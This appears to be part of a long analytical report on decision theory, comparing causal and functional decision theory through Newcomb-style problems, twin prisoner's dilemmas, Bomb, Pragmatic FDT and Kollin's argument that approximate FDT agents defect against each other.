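### Dispositions

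A person's character can partly replace a contract. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier compared straightforward maximisers, who always take the act that is best for them, with constrained maximisers, who cooperate with people they expect to cooperate and defect against everyone else. Straightforward maximisers would do better if nobody could tell the two apart. But Gauthier assumed that people are "translucent", meaning that others can tell which kind they are better than chance but not perfectly.

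How readable they must be depends on the company they keep. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in a population playing single rounds for 5, 3, 1 and 0. Let s be the probability that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and let e be the probability that a straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one. In all other meetings both players defect and get 1. Then

- a constrained maximiser earns 1 + 2rs − (1 − r)e on average;
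- a straightforward maximiser earns 1 + 4re.

Constraint does better when s/e > 2 + (1 − r)/(2r). Mutual recognition has to be more than 2.5 times as likely as being fooled if half the population is constrained, and more than 6.5 times as likely if only one in ten is. Gauthier's case therefore depends on how well people read one another, which we can learn only from experiments.

It is also unclear where these dispositions come from, since hardly anyone chooses to become a constrained maximiser. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions act as commitment devices. Suppose someone would get 5 by cheating a cooperative partner and 3 by cooperating, but guilt would make cheating worse for her by more than 2. Cooperating is then better for her, and CDT recommends it. Blushing and other signs of emotion are hard to fake, so other people can sometimes tell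 in advance that she won't cheat them.

Gauthier also claimed that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Derek Parfit denied this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that briefly makes him completely irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. It is rational for him to take the drug, even though what he then does is irrational. On this view, a hitchhiker who has made herself into someone who always pays acts irrationally when she pays at the cash machine, but she was right to become such a person.

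MacAskill extends this approach in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. His "global" version of CDT assesses acts, characters, rules and anything else by their expected effects. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting can be the right act even when a cooperator is the right sort of person to be, because others can tell what she is like or her record affects who she gets to play with. MacAskill doesn't think "rational irrationality" describes this well, because the disposition to cooperate is rational but the act of cooperating isn't, so no single thing is both rational and irrational. He adds that the best decision procedure will be a collection of rough rules that doesn't look like any of the standard theories.

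Global CDT gives a follower of CDT a good reason to bring up her children to keep their promises, but it doesn't change the verdict at the cash machine. If she gets there and finds that she can refuse to pay after all, CDT still recommends refusing, so her good character protects her only if it is strong enough to make her pay anyway.

### An agent that rewrites itself

A machine might be able to choose its character directly. Suppose an agent that follows CDT can replace its decision rule on 1 March. It picks the rule that will have the best effects. Its choice affects any forecast that a predictor makes by examining it after that date, so in those cases it will take one box. The choice can't affect a forecast made in February, so there it will take both boxes, even if the same predictor used the same method and was just as accurate. For the same reason, it will cooperate with a copy of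 itself made in April and defect against one made in January, whereas under FDT the date makes no difference in either case.

The rewritten agent also follows some of FDT's extreme recommendations. When a CDT agent looks ahead to a case like Bomb, it compares the expected utilities of the two rules, just as an FDT agent does. If the predictor will simulate the agent after the rewrite, the better rule is to take Left, and the agent must then take Left even if it sees a bomb there. In MacAskill's version, the predictor died long ago, so the simulation almost certainly happened before the rewrite. In that case the new rule is to take Right, so the agent pays the $100 and survives.

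### A losing bet

None of this helps a follower of CDT who meets a stranger once, anonymously, with no guilt or contract to stop her from defecting. She defects, and loses $999,000 if the stranger happens to be her psychological twin. It also doesn't help with predictions made before she could influence them. Many causal theorists, including Schwarz, think CDT's advice about such predictions is right and see no need to avoid it.

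Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that CDT also leads its followers to give money away. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy, and both know that her prediction is right with probability 0.75. Whichever box he buys has a 25% chance of containing money, so he can expect to lose $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25. He would lose nothing by buying neither.

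CDT nevertheless recommends buying, because he treats the contents of the boxes as unaffected by his choice. Whatever the seller predicted, at least one box contains money, so the probabilities he assigns to each box containing money add up to at least 1. He must therefore assign at least one box a probability of 1/2 or more, which makes that box worth at least $1.50 to him. Once he has paid, he expects the box to be empty and regrets buying it.

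A second version makes the loss certain. The seller predicts on Sunday and offers the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer can't commit on Monday to refusing the boxes, and he foresees that he will buy one on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average. Under CDT, he should pay the $0.20, although he could refuse both offers and lose nothing.

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider several replies that a causal theorist might make. One is that nobody could predict the buyer well enough, but the seller only has to do better than chance. If she is right 51% of the time, she can put $2.02 in each box she expects him not to take. He will then value at least one box at $1.01 or more, but the box he takes will be worth about $0.99 on average. People are often at least that predictable. One online rock-paper-scissors program had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds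 by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. The buyer could toss a coin to decide, but orthodox CDT never strictly prefers doing so, and a seller who saw him toss it could empty the boxes.

A causal theorist could instead say that such cases lie outside the theory's scope, or that an agent's perspective legitimately changes over time. Oesterheld and Conitzer respond that the cases closely resemble Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show CDT at its best. They accept that perspectives can change, but in Newcomb's problem the change comes when the agent loses causal control over the box, and nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday.

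Some revisions of CDT do better. Under one of them, the buyer considers several probability distributions and judges each option by the least favourable. He refuses both boxes, since each is probably empty on some distribution, and he still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Another revision requires a choice to be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best once the buyer knows he will make it. This doesn't help if he can't choose at random. If he knows he will buy one box, the other looks better, and if he knows he will refuse, both look worth buying. Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that the original offer is a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT.

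That seems right about the orthodox formula, but it has less bearing on how followers of CDT will fare in practice. A follower of CDT would keep her money if she never bet against people who are good at predicting her. Before the seller made the prediction, CDT would have recommended adopting that rule. On Tuesday, however, it recommends breaking the rule, so she keeps her money only by going against CDT.

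### Escapes that apply the theory in full

Most of the other escapes don't require her to fall short in this way. A player who cooperates to protect her reputation, or because her opponent may be a conditional cooperator, does exactly what CDT recommends. So does someone who pays because she signed a contract or would otherwise feel guilty. Neyman's players also maximise strictly, but they choose among automata rather than single moves, and their limits prevent them from cooperating until the end and then defecting.

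The exceptions are Radner's players, who pass up an available gain, and people whose dispositions make them act against CDT's advice at the time. An agent that rewrites itself both follows CDT and departs from it, since CDT recommends the rewriting but would reject some of the choices that result. A perfect follower of CDT would therefore avoid most of the theory's extremes in ordinary life, without any help from cognitive limitations. The same would be true of FDT only if real situations lacked whatever makes its advice extreme, such as a predictor accurate enough for the stakes. In situations that do have such features, an agent that approximates FDT can avoid the extremes only by departing from the theory.

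## First view: an agent that applies the theory in part mostly acts like a causal reasoner

FDT and CDT give the same advice when nobody's behaviour depends on the agent's decision function. An approximator who overlooks such a dependence, doubts it or can't bring herself to act on it will therefore tend to do what CDT recommends. If this happens in most cases, she avoids FDT's extreme recommendations by acting like a causal reasoner. Wei Dai, whose updateless decision theory (UDT) was a forerunner of FDT, holds a similar view of humans. Whether this view is right depends on what stops the agent from fully following FDT and on how much is at stake.

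### Four limits, tested on Bomb

In Bomb, under FDT an agent who sees the bomb should take Left and burn, while under CDT she should pay $100 for Right. An agent that approximates FDT can fall short of it here in at least four ways.

She may not be certain that the bomb's placement depends on her policy. If the predictor's simulation didn't match her, the bomb is there whatever her policy is. If she values her life at $10 million, any doubt above the 1 in 100,000 worked out earlier makes Right the better policy. Under FDT she should also take her doubts into account, so taking Right doesn't violate the theory.

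She may keep to her earlier policy about some observations but not others. *Updateless Decision Theory* describes a follower of UDT as behaving as if she had made every commitment she would have liked to make. A less thorough follower might reconsider whenever a commitment would cost her more than, say, $10,000. She would still leave the $1,000 in the transparent box, pay the driver who rescued her from the desert and hand the mugger his $100, but she would take Right in Bomb. This limit would hurt her if the driver asked for $20,000. She would foresee that she would refuse to pay once she was safe, the driver would probably foresee it too, and she would lose a life she values at $1,000,000 in that story. FDT gives her no reason to set the limit at $10,000 or any other amount.

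She may be unable to carry out the best policy. Suppose she judges that Left is best but can never make her hand reach for it. A faithful simulation can't reach for it either, so the predictor puts a bomb in Left, and she pays $100 and lives. She would be in more danger if her resolve failed only sometimes. Suppose she takes Left half the time on seeing the bomb, and the simulation independently does the same. Half the time the simulation takes Right, so the bomb is real, and in half of those cases she takes Left, so she dies in one case out of four. MacAskill's predictor errs far too rarely for this to happen, because it must also foresee her lapses, but a more realistic predictor could easily miss them.

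Finally, she may lack the computing power to find the dependence. In Bomb, she learns of it mostly from the note. Without the note, she would see only a bomb and a price, and might never suspect that anyone had simulated her. She would then reason causally and take Right.

Any of the four limits can therefore keep her away from the bomb. But only an agent who never finds a dependence follows CDT in every case, including against her twin. With any of the other three limits, she still follows FDT in some cases, and even a lack of computing power doesn't always make her follow CDT.

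### When more computing power changes the choice

Gary Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem, known on LessWrong as "agent simulates predictor", in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. The predictor relies on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power, not a detailed simulation. The agent follows UDT and can simulate the predictor completely, so it can calculate what is in box B before choosing. Once it knows that, it no longer treats the contents as depending on its choice, and it takes both boxes. The predictor can foresee this, so it leaves box B empty.

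*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, a post by the user orthonormal, makes the problem precise with two programs that search for proofs. One searches in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The other searches in ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, which are stronger and imply that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true.

In the version that ends well, the predictor has unlimited time and uses Peano arithmetic.

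1. The predictor looks for a proof that the agent takes one box or a proof that it takes both. It fills box B only if it finds the former.
2. The agent looks through proofs in ZFC up to some large length N. It first looks for a proof that one of its acts leads to $1,001,000, then for one that leads to $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. It performs the first act for which it finds such a proof, and takes both boxes if it finds none.
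3. The agent's search must end, so Peano arithmetic can trace it step by step and prove what the agent does. ZFC can prove this fact about Peano arithmetic, and can also prove that Peano arithmetic makes no mistakes. It follows in ZFC that the agent takes one box if and only if the predictor finds a proof that it does.
4. The agent can therefore prove that taking one box leads to $1,000,000. If ZFC is consistent, it can't prove that any act leads to $1,001,000. It takes one box and finds it full.

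In the version that ends badly for the agent, the two programs swap methods. The predictor now searches ZFC up to length N, and the agent has unlimited time in Peano arithmetic. This time the predictor's search must end, so the agent can trace it and prove what box B contains. If the box is full, the agent proves that taking both leads to $1,001,000. If it is empty, the agent proves that taking both leads to $1,000 and finds no proof of anything better. It takes both boxes in either case. The predictor can prove this in ZFC, so it leaves box B empty and the agent gets $1,000.

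A commenter on the post points out that the losing agent can't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so one could argue that taking both boxes is right for it. The commenter still finds the result worrying, because the agent proves that taking one box would get it $0 and fails to prove that doing so would get it $1,000,000.

A similar problem arises between players. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a game that Vladimir Slepnev described in 2011 and that Soares and Fallenstein took up. A human and a program that can simulate the human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each receives the amount they wrote, and otherwise both receive nothing. The human knows that the program can simulate them and writes 9. The program's simulation predicts the 9, so the program does best by writing 1, and the human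 gets nine times as much despite being the weaker player.

In these cases, more computing power pushes the agent towards the act CDT recommends. Someone who can't work out what the predictor did has to treat the prediction as uncertain when she reasons about her choice, so she may take one box where a UDT agent with more computing power would take both. Most people facing a good predictor would be in her position.

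The powerful agent could avoid the loss by deciding in advance not to let its calculation influence its choice. It would have to treat the results of its reasoning the way an updateless agent treats its observations. This is called logical updatelessness, and Dai writes in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* that it isn't clear how to make the most obvious version work.

### Pragmatic FDT

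An agent that approximates FDT and finds no dependence falls back on CDT because it can do no better. Pragmatic FDT, the modified theory whose account of Bomb was discussed earlier, makes this fallback an explicit rule. It was published in 2026 on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. An agent following the theory decides in four steps.

1. She works out which act CDT recommends and what its expected utility is.
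2. She looks for processes in the world that probably compute the same function as her own decision process, using the ordinary methods by which people judge such things.
3. For each match, she finds the policy that would be best if her choosing it also settled what the other process does. She weights the result by the probability that the match is real. For the case where it isn't, she assumes that the world responds as CDT says it would.
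4. If the best of these policies has a higher expected utility than CDT's act, she adopts it. Otherwise she does what CDT recommends.

The second step needs a test for when two processes compute the same function, and MacAskill doubts that there is a fact of the matter. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly where an ordinary one shows none. If the sign means "negative" in that country, the calculator works out the sum and then reverses its sign. If it means "positive", the calculator runs the same algorithm as an ordinary one and differs only in notation. MacAskill thinks that nothing in the machine itself determines which description is right. He adds that on most accounts of computation a physical process runs very many algorithms at once, so some part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's decision process,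 and she would then have to imagine the economy changing with her choice.

Pragmatic FDT requires only a translation between the two processes. Let f be the agent's decision function and g the function that the other process computes. They match if there is a reversible translation φ such that

g = φ ∘ f ∘ φ⁻¹

To get g's output, one translates its input into f's terms, applies f, and translates the answer back. For the calculators, φ leaves the inputs unchanged and reverses the sign of the outputs, so the calculators match regardless of what the minus sign means. The translation may cover only some inputs. For example, two negotiators from the same culture might match only in how they respond to a very low offer.

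The match must also be "exploitable", meaning that she can understand it well enough to gain by acting on it. This condition excludes the US economy, since nobody has proposed a match between it and a person's brain that she could use. She must also be able to carry out the policy. A hitchhiker may be unable to look perfectly trustworthy at will, but she may be able to make herself willing to pay by dwelling on her gratitude to the driver.

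Some matches are easy to check, such as a copy of the agent or the same program on another machine. Two different programs that do the same task take more work to compare, and a process whose insides she can't see takes even more. She can feed it many inputs and look for one where its output differs from hers. If a predictor claims a good record, she can run randomised trials to find out whether it tracks her decision or something that accompanies it. Suppose it looks for a gene that goes with taking both boxes 99.9% of the time. Her choice doesn't alter her genes, so she finds no usable match and takes both boxes.

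Often the agent will find nothing and follow CDT, as the first view predicts. Even in Bomb, the third step would stop almost any real person from taking Left, because she could hardly be sure enough that the simulation matched her. The theory fails, as its author admits, against a predictor who rewards the agent for choosing the policy she ranks second.

Pragmatic FDT doesn't explain where the probabilities in the third step come from. It is fairly easy to judge that two chess programs always pick the same move by watching them play, but much harder to estimate the chance that a stranger's decision would have changed with one's own. A follower who guesses too low will behave like a causal reasoner even when she shouldn't.

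### Must the advice switch abruptly?

MacAskill argues that FDT fails to recommend taking one box in most versions of Newcomb's problem. A predictor can do better than chance without running the agent's algorithm or anything like it. It might know how the agent has acted before, or that Scots tend to take one box and the English both. It might have painted the transparent box the agent's favourite colour, knowing that she will struggle not to pick it up. FDT would most naturally treat these as mere correlations and recommend taking both boxes, as CDT does. A supporter of the first view can welcome this, but MacAskill considers it a failure, since the appeal of taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor made its forecast.

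MacAskill adds that there is no sharp line between a mere correlation and a prediction. Suppose some physical process, such as a brain lesion, tends to make people take one box and also tends to cause money to appear in box B. FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose instead that someone examines the lesion and puts money in box B if the lesion will make the agent take only that box. FDT's supporters will presumably want to recommend one box here, although the lesion still determines everything. The person examining the lesion might only partly understand what she is doing, or not understand it at all. One can also imagine the lesion itself becoming gradually more complicated until it resembles a predictor. Somewhere in such a series FDT must switch from recommending two boxes to recommending one, and MacAskill finds it very implausible that a tiny physical change could make that difference.

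The defender of pragmatic FDT replies that the advice may switch more than once, and should.

- If the predictor goes only by nationality, the agent's choice can't change her nationality, so she takes both boxes. A Scot who takes one box here is overrating the predictor.
- If the predictor is a shrewd person with a good instinct for character, there is some connection with her decision, but she should usually take both boxes, and the predictor will usually expect it.
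- If the predictor simulates her, she takes one box.
- If she is clever enough to detect whether she is in the simulation, she takes one box there and both in reality, and collects $1,001,000.

The advice switches only where a usable match appears or disappears, so on this account it changes because what she can achieve changes.

The reply is convincing about the two ends of the series but weaker about the shrewd person. If there is a 1% chance that this person's forecast depends on the agent's decision, taking one box raises the chance that box B is full by one percentage point. The agent gains an expected $10,000 by giving up the $1,000 in box A, so under the third step of pragmatic FDT she should take one box. The author's verdict is right only if the shrewd person bases the forecast on something the agent's decision doesn't affect, such as the agent's general manner.

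An approximator who thinks in probabilities can also answer MacAskill without relying on a list of predictor types. As the predictor becomes more sophisticated, she gradually becomes more confident that the forecast depends on her. Her choice flips at some point, but the two options are worth the same to her there, so it matters little which she picks. Choices also flip this way under CDT, as when someone decides to carry an umbrella once the chance of rain is high enough.

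The ideal theory still has this problem. An agent who knew every physical detail would have no uncertainty to make the change gradual. The predictor would either count as computing her function or not, so a tiny alteration could change the value of taking one box by almost $1,000,000. FDT could avoid this if dependence came in degrees, but that would require a theory of similarity between algorithms, which nobody has yet worked out.

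### How strongly are people's choices linked?

*Application of functional updateless timeless decision theory to everyday life*, a wiki page of collected opinions, quotes Dai as saying that UDT probably gives people the same advice as standard decision theory, including on voting, giving to charity and deciding whether to have children. He reasons that "logical correlations between ordinary humans are probably pretty low". He calls this just an intuition, since he doesn't know how to do the calculations, but he feels obliged to push back against overenthusiastic uses of a theory so closely associated with him.

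The intuition is plausible. Two people deciding whether to give to the same charity may differ in their tolerance for risk, their moral views and their guesses about what everyone else will do. Even if both give, they may have reasoned quite differently, in which case neither decision depends on the other.

People also have no good way to measure how closely their decisions are linked to other people's. Dai points out in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* that UDT assumes an agent with access to its own source code, for which correlation with another program is a well-defined mathematical problem. People don't have that access. A commenter replies that people may have something like it unconsciously, in their sense of what kind of mind counts as "me". That sense might help someone recognise a near-copy of herself, but it is hard to see how she could use it to judge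 whether a stranger in the next voting booth is 1% or 10% like her.

One participant in the discussion of the LessWrong post *Three reasons to cooperate* is less sceptical, and expects the effective correlation to be much larger for someone who uses UDT. Another agrees if UDT means EDT with updatelessness added, but expects the effect to be "pretty minor in practice" if UDT means FDT, because logical dependence seems to break so easily. They disagree partly about which connections count. An EDT agent treats her own choice as evidence about similar people, so she can use any correlation that remains after she has taken everything else into account, whereas FDT requires her choice and theirs to come from the same computation.

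The wiki page also summarises three reasons why Caspar Oesterheld, in a 2017 paper on cooperation across distant universes, thinks superrational cooperation matters little on Earth. In superrational cooperation, people cooperate because they expect others who reason as they do to cooperate too.

Oesterheld first argues that Earth has comparatively few agents, so the causal effects of an act outweigh whatever it implies about other people's choices. In a vast universe, an enormous number of agents could reason the way a given agent does, and their choices could matter more than anything she causes directly. He also says that most people don't reason superrationally. An agent gains nothing by asking what her reasoning should conclude if the other player is acting out of habit or doing what his friends do.

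Finally, he argues that wherever superrational cooperation might have happened on Earth, causal cooperation is possible too, even if people's choices were strongly linked. Colleagues who reason alike may also meet every day, which gives a follower of CDT causal reasons to cooperate. So an agent that approximates FDT might act like a causal reasoner in ordinary life partly because causal reasoners often cooperate there too. The argument doesn't cover one-time anonymous meetings.

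Her decisions are also likely to closely resemble those she makes on other days. According to the wiki page, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz has argued that reasoning in the style of timeless decision theory, FDT's predecessor, helped him lose weight. Someone deciding whether to skip their diet today will face much the same question tomorrow, and will probably weigh the same considerations. But even here, today's choice influences tomorrow's by strengthening or weakening a habit, so CDT might also recommend keeping to the diet.

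Voting shows why low correlations alone don't establish Dai's conclusion. Suppose a million people share the agent's politics, and each has only a 0.01% chance of deciding whether to vote by a process that gives the same answer as hers. Her decision to vote then adds 100 votes on average besides her own. If a single vote has a one in ten million chance of changing the result, her decision has a chance of about one in 100,000, which might well be enough to make voting worthwhile for her. *What are the open problems in human rationality* lists what UDT implies about voting as an unsolved question, and that seems fairer than a confident answer either way.

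### How much dependence is enough

Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists* mentions problems in which even small correlations are enough to change the decision. The simple calculations below, which are this report's own, show which problems these are.

Let q be the probability that the other player mirrors the agent, so that he cooperates if she does and defects if she does. Otherwise he cooperates with some probability r whatever she does. With the payoffs of the twin's dilemma,

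- cooperating is worth q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × r × $1,000,000;
- defecting is worth $1,000 + (1 − q) × r × $1,000,000.

The terms containing r cancel, so cooperating is better when q × $1,000,000 > $1,000, or q > 0.1%. This is equivalent to the earlier threshold of 0.5005, which was the chance that the two choices match for any reason, because unrelated choices already match half the time if r is 1/2.

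In the more ordinary game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating is worth 3q + 3r(1 − q) and defecting is worth q + (1 + 4r)(1 − q). Cooperating is better when 2q > (1 + r)(1 − q), which simplifies to q > (1 + r)/(3 + r). If r is 1/2, q must exceed 3/7, or about 43%. The threshold is at least 1/3 for any r.

In general, she should depart from CDT if q times what she gains when the dependence is real exceeds (1 − q) times what she loses when it isn't. The table applies this rule to the cases described so far, assuming that any real dependence is perfect. The figures for the hitchhiker, the mugging, the leg and Bomb also assume that she judges her policy in the updateless way. For the sleeper who must later cut off her leg, losing the leg is counted as a tenth as bad as never waking up.

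| Case | Gain if the dependence is real | Loss if it isn't | Smallest q at which she departs from CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $999,000 | $1,000 | 0.1% |
| Twin's dilemma | $999,000 | $1,000 | 0.1% |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | $999,000 | At most $1,000 | 0.1% or less |
| Counterfactual mugging | $4,950 | $50 | 1% |
| Cutting off a leg | 90% of the value of waking | At most 10% of that value | 10% or less |
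| Dilemma with 5, 3, 1 and 0, r = 1/2 | 2 | 1.5 | 43% |
| Bomb, with death at $10 million | $100 | $9,999,900 | 99.999% |

An approximator who puts q at 5% would defect in the ordinary dilemma and take Right in Bomb, so the first view describes her well in those cases. But she would also cooperate with her twin, pay the driver and pay the mugger. If she put q at 15%, she would cut off her leg. Weak dependence protects her when she has a lot to lose and little to gain, but she can still follow advice that people find absurd.

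Even in Bomb, she is safe only because the fee is small. If Right cost $1 million instead of $100, taking Left would save her $1 million if the dependence was real and leave her $9 million worse off than paying the fee if it wasn't. She would therefore take Left if q were above 90%. That act would be just as gruesome, and she could be far less sure of the set-up than she would have to be with the $100 fee.

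Values of q that high are most plausible among machines that run the same program. Arbital's *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample* presents a case from Dai in which 99 agents follow logical decision theory, the family of theories that includes FDT, and one follows CDT. Each agent plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against every other, and in Dai's version nobody knows which one follows CDT. Each of the 99 knows that 98 of its 99 opponents will choose as it does, so q is about 99% and all of them cooperate. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each earns 98 × 3 = 294, compared with 99 if everyone defected. The CDT agent defects and earns 99 × 5 = 495.

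Dai takes this as a puzzle for theories like his, because the causal reasoner does not want to become more like the others. A commenter replies that you always profit when people believe their choices are tied to yours and you know they aren't. An approximator would have the same advantage if it were the only one that failed to apply the theory. But if all 99 failed in the same way, each would earn only 99.

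## Second view: approximation destroys the cooperation too

The 99 agents in Dai's tournament cooperate because each knows that the others choose exactly as it does. Agents that approximate FDT can't be sure of this, because each takes its own shortcuts. In *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* (2022), Sylvester Kollin argues that even a slight difference between their shortcuts makes two followers of FDT defect against each other. If he is right, approximators lose the cooperation that makes FDT attractive and may still follow its extreme recommendations.

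### A separate node for each approximation

In FDT's graph for the twin's dilemma, one node represents the decision function that both players compute. Arrows run from it to both players' acts, so a player who imagines a different output imagines both acts changing together. Kollin thinks of this node as an enormous table that lists an act for every situation. He states his argument for updateless decision theory with logical counterfactuals and means it to apply to FDT too.

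1. Real agents can't carry out the ideal calculation. They might estimate expected utilities from random samples, use rough probabilities, and rely on rules of thumb when planning is too hard.
2. Two agents will probably do this differently, so their tables differ somewhere. They therefore compute different functions, and each function gets its own node.
3. Both approximate the same ideal, so arrows run from a node for the ideal theory to each approximation, and from each approximation to that player's act. Kollin pictures an approximation as the ideal with some noise added, though he concedes that he has no great argument for drawing these arrows.
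4. A player who imagines a different output changes the node for her own approximation. Her act lies downstream, so it changes too. The ideal lies upstream and her opponent's approximation is on another branch, so both stay as they were.
5. With her opponent's act held fixed, she does better by defecting whatever he does. He reasons in the same way, and both defect.

Kollin compares this with an odd form of CDT that treats a perfect physical copy of an agent as the same agent. A follower of that theory would cooperate with her copy, but would stop if the copy's room were painted a slightly different colour. Nobody would count such cooperation in CDT's favour. He grants that FDT is somewhat less fragile, because two bodies can differ in many ways and still run the same algorithm.

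A defender can reply that the two players might happen to approximate FDT in exactly the same way. Kollin answers that there are probably infinitely many ways to approximate a theory, so the chance of this is too small to matter. Whether it is too small depends on the stakes. The ordinary dilemma requires a chance of one in three, which two strangers will never come close to. At the twin's stakes, the required chance is one in a thousand. Even that seems too much to hope for between two people, but two computers running the same program could easily meet it.

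### Conditioning instead of intervening

Kollin thinks a different version of the theory would keep the cooperation. A follower of this version still chooses in the updateless way, but she asks how likely her opponent is to cooperate given that her own approximation recommends cooperating, instead of setting a node in a graph and tracing what depends on it. Her conclusion is evidence about what the ideal recommends, and therefore about what another approximation of it will recommend. This works even if the two approximations aren't identical, as long as they are similar enough.

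A simple calculation shows how similar. Suppose each player does what the ideal recommends with probability 0.9, and their errors are unrelated. Before deliberating, a player thinks the ideal is equally likely to recommend cooperating or defecting. If she cooperates, her opponent cooperates with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If she defects, he cooperates with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0,

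- cooperating is worth 0.82 × 3 = 2.46;
- defecting is worth 0.18 × 5 + 0.82 × 1 = 1.72.

So she cooperates, and she would do so as long as both players were accurate more than about 83% of the time.

But her own conclusion is weaker evidence of what her opponent will do if she already has a good idea of what the ideal recommends. Suppose she starts out 99% sure that it recommends cooperating. Her opponent then cooperates with probability 0.90 if she does and 0.83 if she doesn't. Cooperating is worth about 2.70 and defecting about 4.33, so she defects. At the twin's stakes, she would keep cooperating until she was about 99.99% sure.

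Kollin allows for this by requiring that nothing "screens off" the correlation, meaning that a player knows nothing that would make her own choice uninformative about her opponent's. This condition is more demanding than it looks, because anyone who has studied the prisoner's dilemma probably has a firm opinion about what their theory recommends there. The evidential version would be stronger if the players also tended to make the same mistakes, as two people with the same teacher might.

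Kollin mentions other ways the cooperation could fail. Working out every correlation takes a lot of computation, and in most situations an agent comes close to the evidential answer by considering only causal effects. An agent with little computing power might therefore approximate the evidential theory by reasoning causally, and defect. The correlation could also be weak if two developers started their AI systems from different basic principles and each system then refined its own. Kollin also mentions Troll Bridge, a logical puzzle in which people usually take the causal version to be right, but is unsure what to conclude from it.

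Kollin has shown that FDT's supporters might do better with the evidential version, but that version also lacks a full definition. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that some functional decision theorists hope for a version of this kind. It faces much the same obstacle as the original, because nobody has a formal account of probabilities conditional on false logical statements.

### Attempts to restore the link

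Caspar Oesterheld suggested to Kollin that two bounded agents might follow the ideal exactly in some situations and approximate it only in the rest. The prisoner's dilemma is simple enough for both players to follow it exactly. They would then compute the same function, so the two would again share a node.

Kollin replies that the players would have to divide the situations in exactly the same way. If one player follows the ideal in a single situation where the other doesn't, their tables for the "easy" part differ, and so do their functions. Each would also need to be confident that the other had divided the situations the same way, which is unlikely if one has more computing power and can follow the ideal more often. Treating every situation separately would avoid the problem, but agents may not be able to list all the situations, especially if there are no clear boundaries between them.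 Also, hardly anyone follows the ideal exactly in important real decisions, because they are so messy.

The point about messy decisions is good, but requiring identical divisions seems too strict. Two calculators can give different square roots and still give the same answer for 6288 + 1048. In FDT's formula, an agent sets her function's output on one particular input, not on every input. If both players correctly work out what the ideal recommends in this dilemma, their behaviour in other situations doesn't seem to matter.

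But the formula causes a different problem, because its input includes the agent's probabilities, her graph and everything she has observed. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* points out that an FDT agent considers changing the theory's recommendation only for agents who share all of these exactly, and no two people do. Even two perfect followers of FDT would evaluate the function on different inputs, so they would need a further reason to think their answers must match. Kollin notes a similar problem in games where the players have different payoffs, as they do in most real dilemmas. Ideal players could solve it by choosing a policy for both sides at once, such as "cooperate as player one, and cooperate as player two", but he expects the asymmetry to cause more trouble for approximators, including evidential ones.

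Another hope is that all sensible agents would converge on the same obvious way to approximate FDT, which game theorists would call a Schelling point. Kollin agrees that agents might converge to some degree, but thinks this helps the evidential version more, since any convergence strengthens the correlation. The causal version needs them to converge exactly. To match a weaker agent, one with plenty of computing power would then have to imitate its shortcuts, and so do worse by the ideal theory's standards.

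One proposal, which Kollin credits to Lukas Finnveden, is for each player to imagine that she is the ideal agent. She can't work out everything the ideal agent would recommend, but she knows that both players' approximations derive from it. So she reasons as if she were choosing the ideal agent's output, and treats her opponent's act as depending on hers to the extent that his approximation is accurate. If both players do this, both cooperate.

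Kollin isn't sure this can be made precise. If the player is only pretending to have influence, she has no clear reason to cooperate. Even if the influence is real, he thinks the plan fails.

- Her opponent may not use the same trick. The ideal agent's choice doesn't depend on his, so he defects.
- If he does use it, he imagines that he is the ideal agent and that his opponent is too, so he will cooperate. She can foresee this and get away with defecting. He foresees the same about her, and both defect.

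This reply is less convincing when both players use the trick. Both think "he will cooperate, so I can defect" for the same reasons, so that thought is part of their shared reasoning. If that reasoning ends in defection, both get 1 instead of 3, and a follower of FDT should take this into account. Kollin's conclusion follows only if the other player does not share her last step, which is the point in dispute.

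### "Weakened, but not eliminated"

FDT's developers never accepted that a small difference breaks the link. Yudkowsky and Soares write that if the predictor's model is imperfect, the interdependence is "weakened, but not eliminated". Soares and Levinstein describe a twin that runs only "a close approximation" of the agent's algorithm. Kollin objects that they don't explain why an approximation would be enough. They might mean that the twin probably has exactly the same algorithm, but Kollin has already argued that this is too unlikely.

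The two calculators carry out the same sum even when a cosmic ray corrupts one display. Two approximators are more like calculators that take different shortcuts. Suppose one rounds each number to the nearest hundred before adding, so that 6288 + 1048 becomes 6300 + 1000 and it shows 7300. The other drops the last two digits of each number and shows 7200. Someone who sees 7300 on the first can be sure that the second shows 7100, 7200 or 7300, so the first display is still good evidence about the second. Now suppose she imagines the first display showing 9000. The second display changes too if she pictures the two numbers having a different sum, but not if she pictures only the rounding coming out differently. FDT's formula doesn't specify which she should picture, because it takes the graph as given.

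Predictors differ from twins because a predictor models the agent herself, whereas a twin who also approximates the theory merely resembles her. In Soares and Levinstein's "Cheating Death in Damascus", Death predicts which city a traveller will be in and waits for her there. They point out that he could do this by looking her up in an appointment book, without running a copy of her reasoning. If she thinks the book is reliable, she will regard its entry for her as depending on what her decision function returns.

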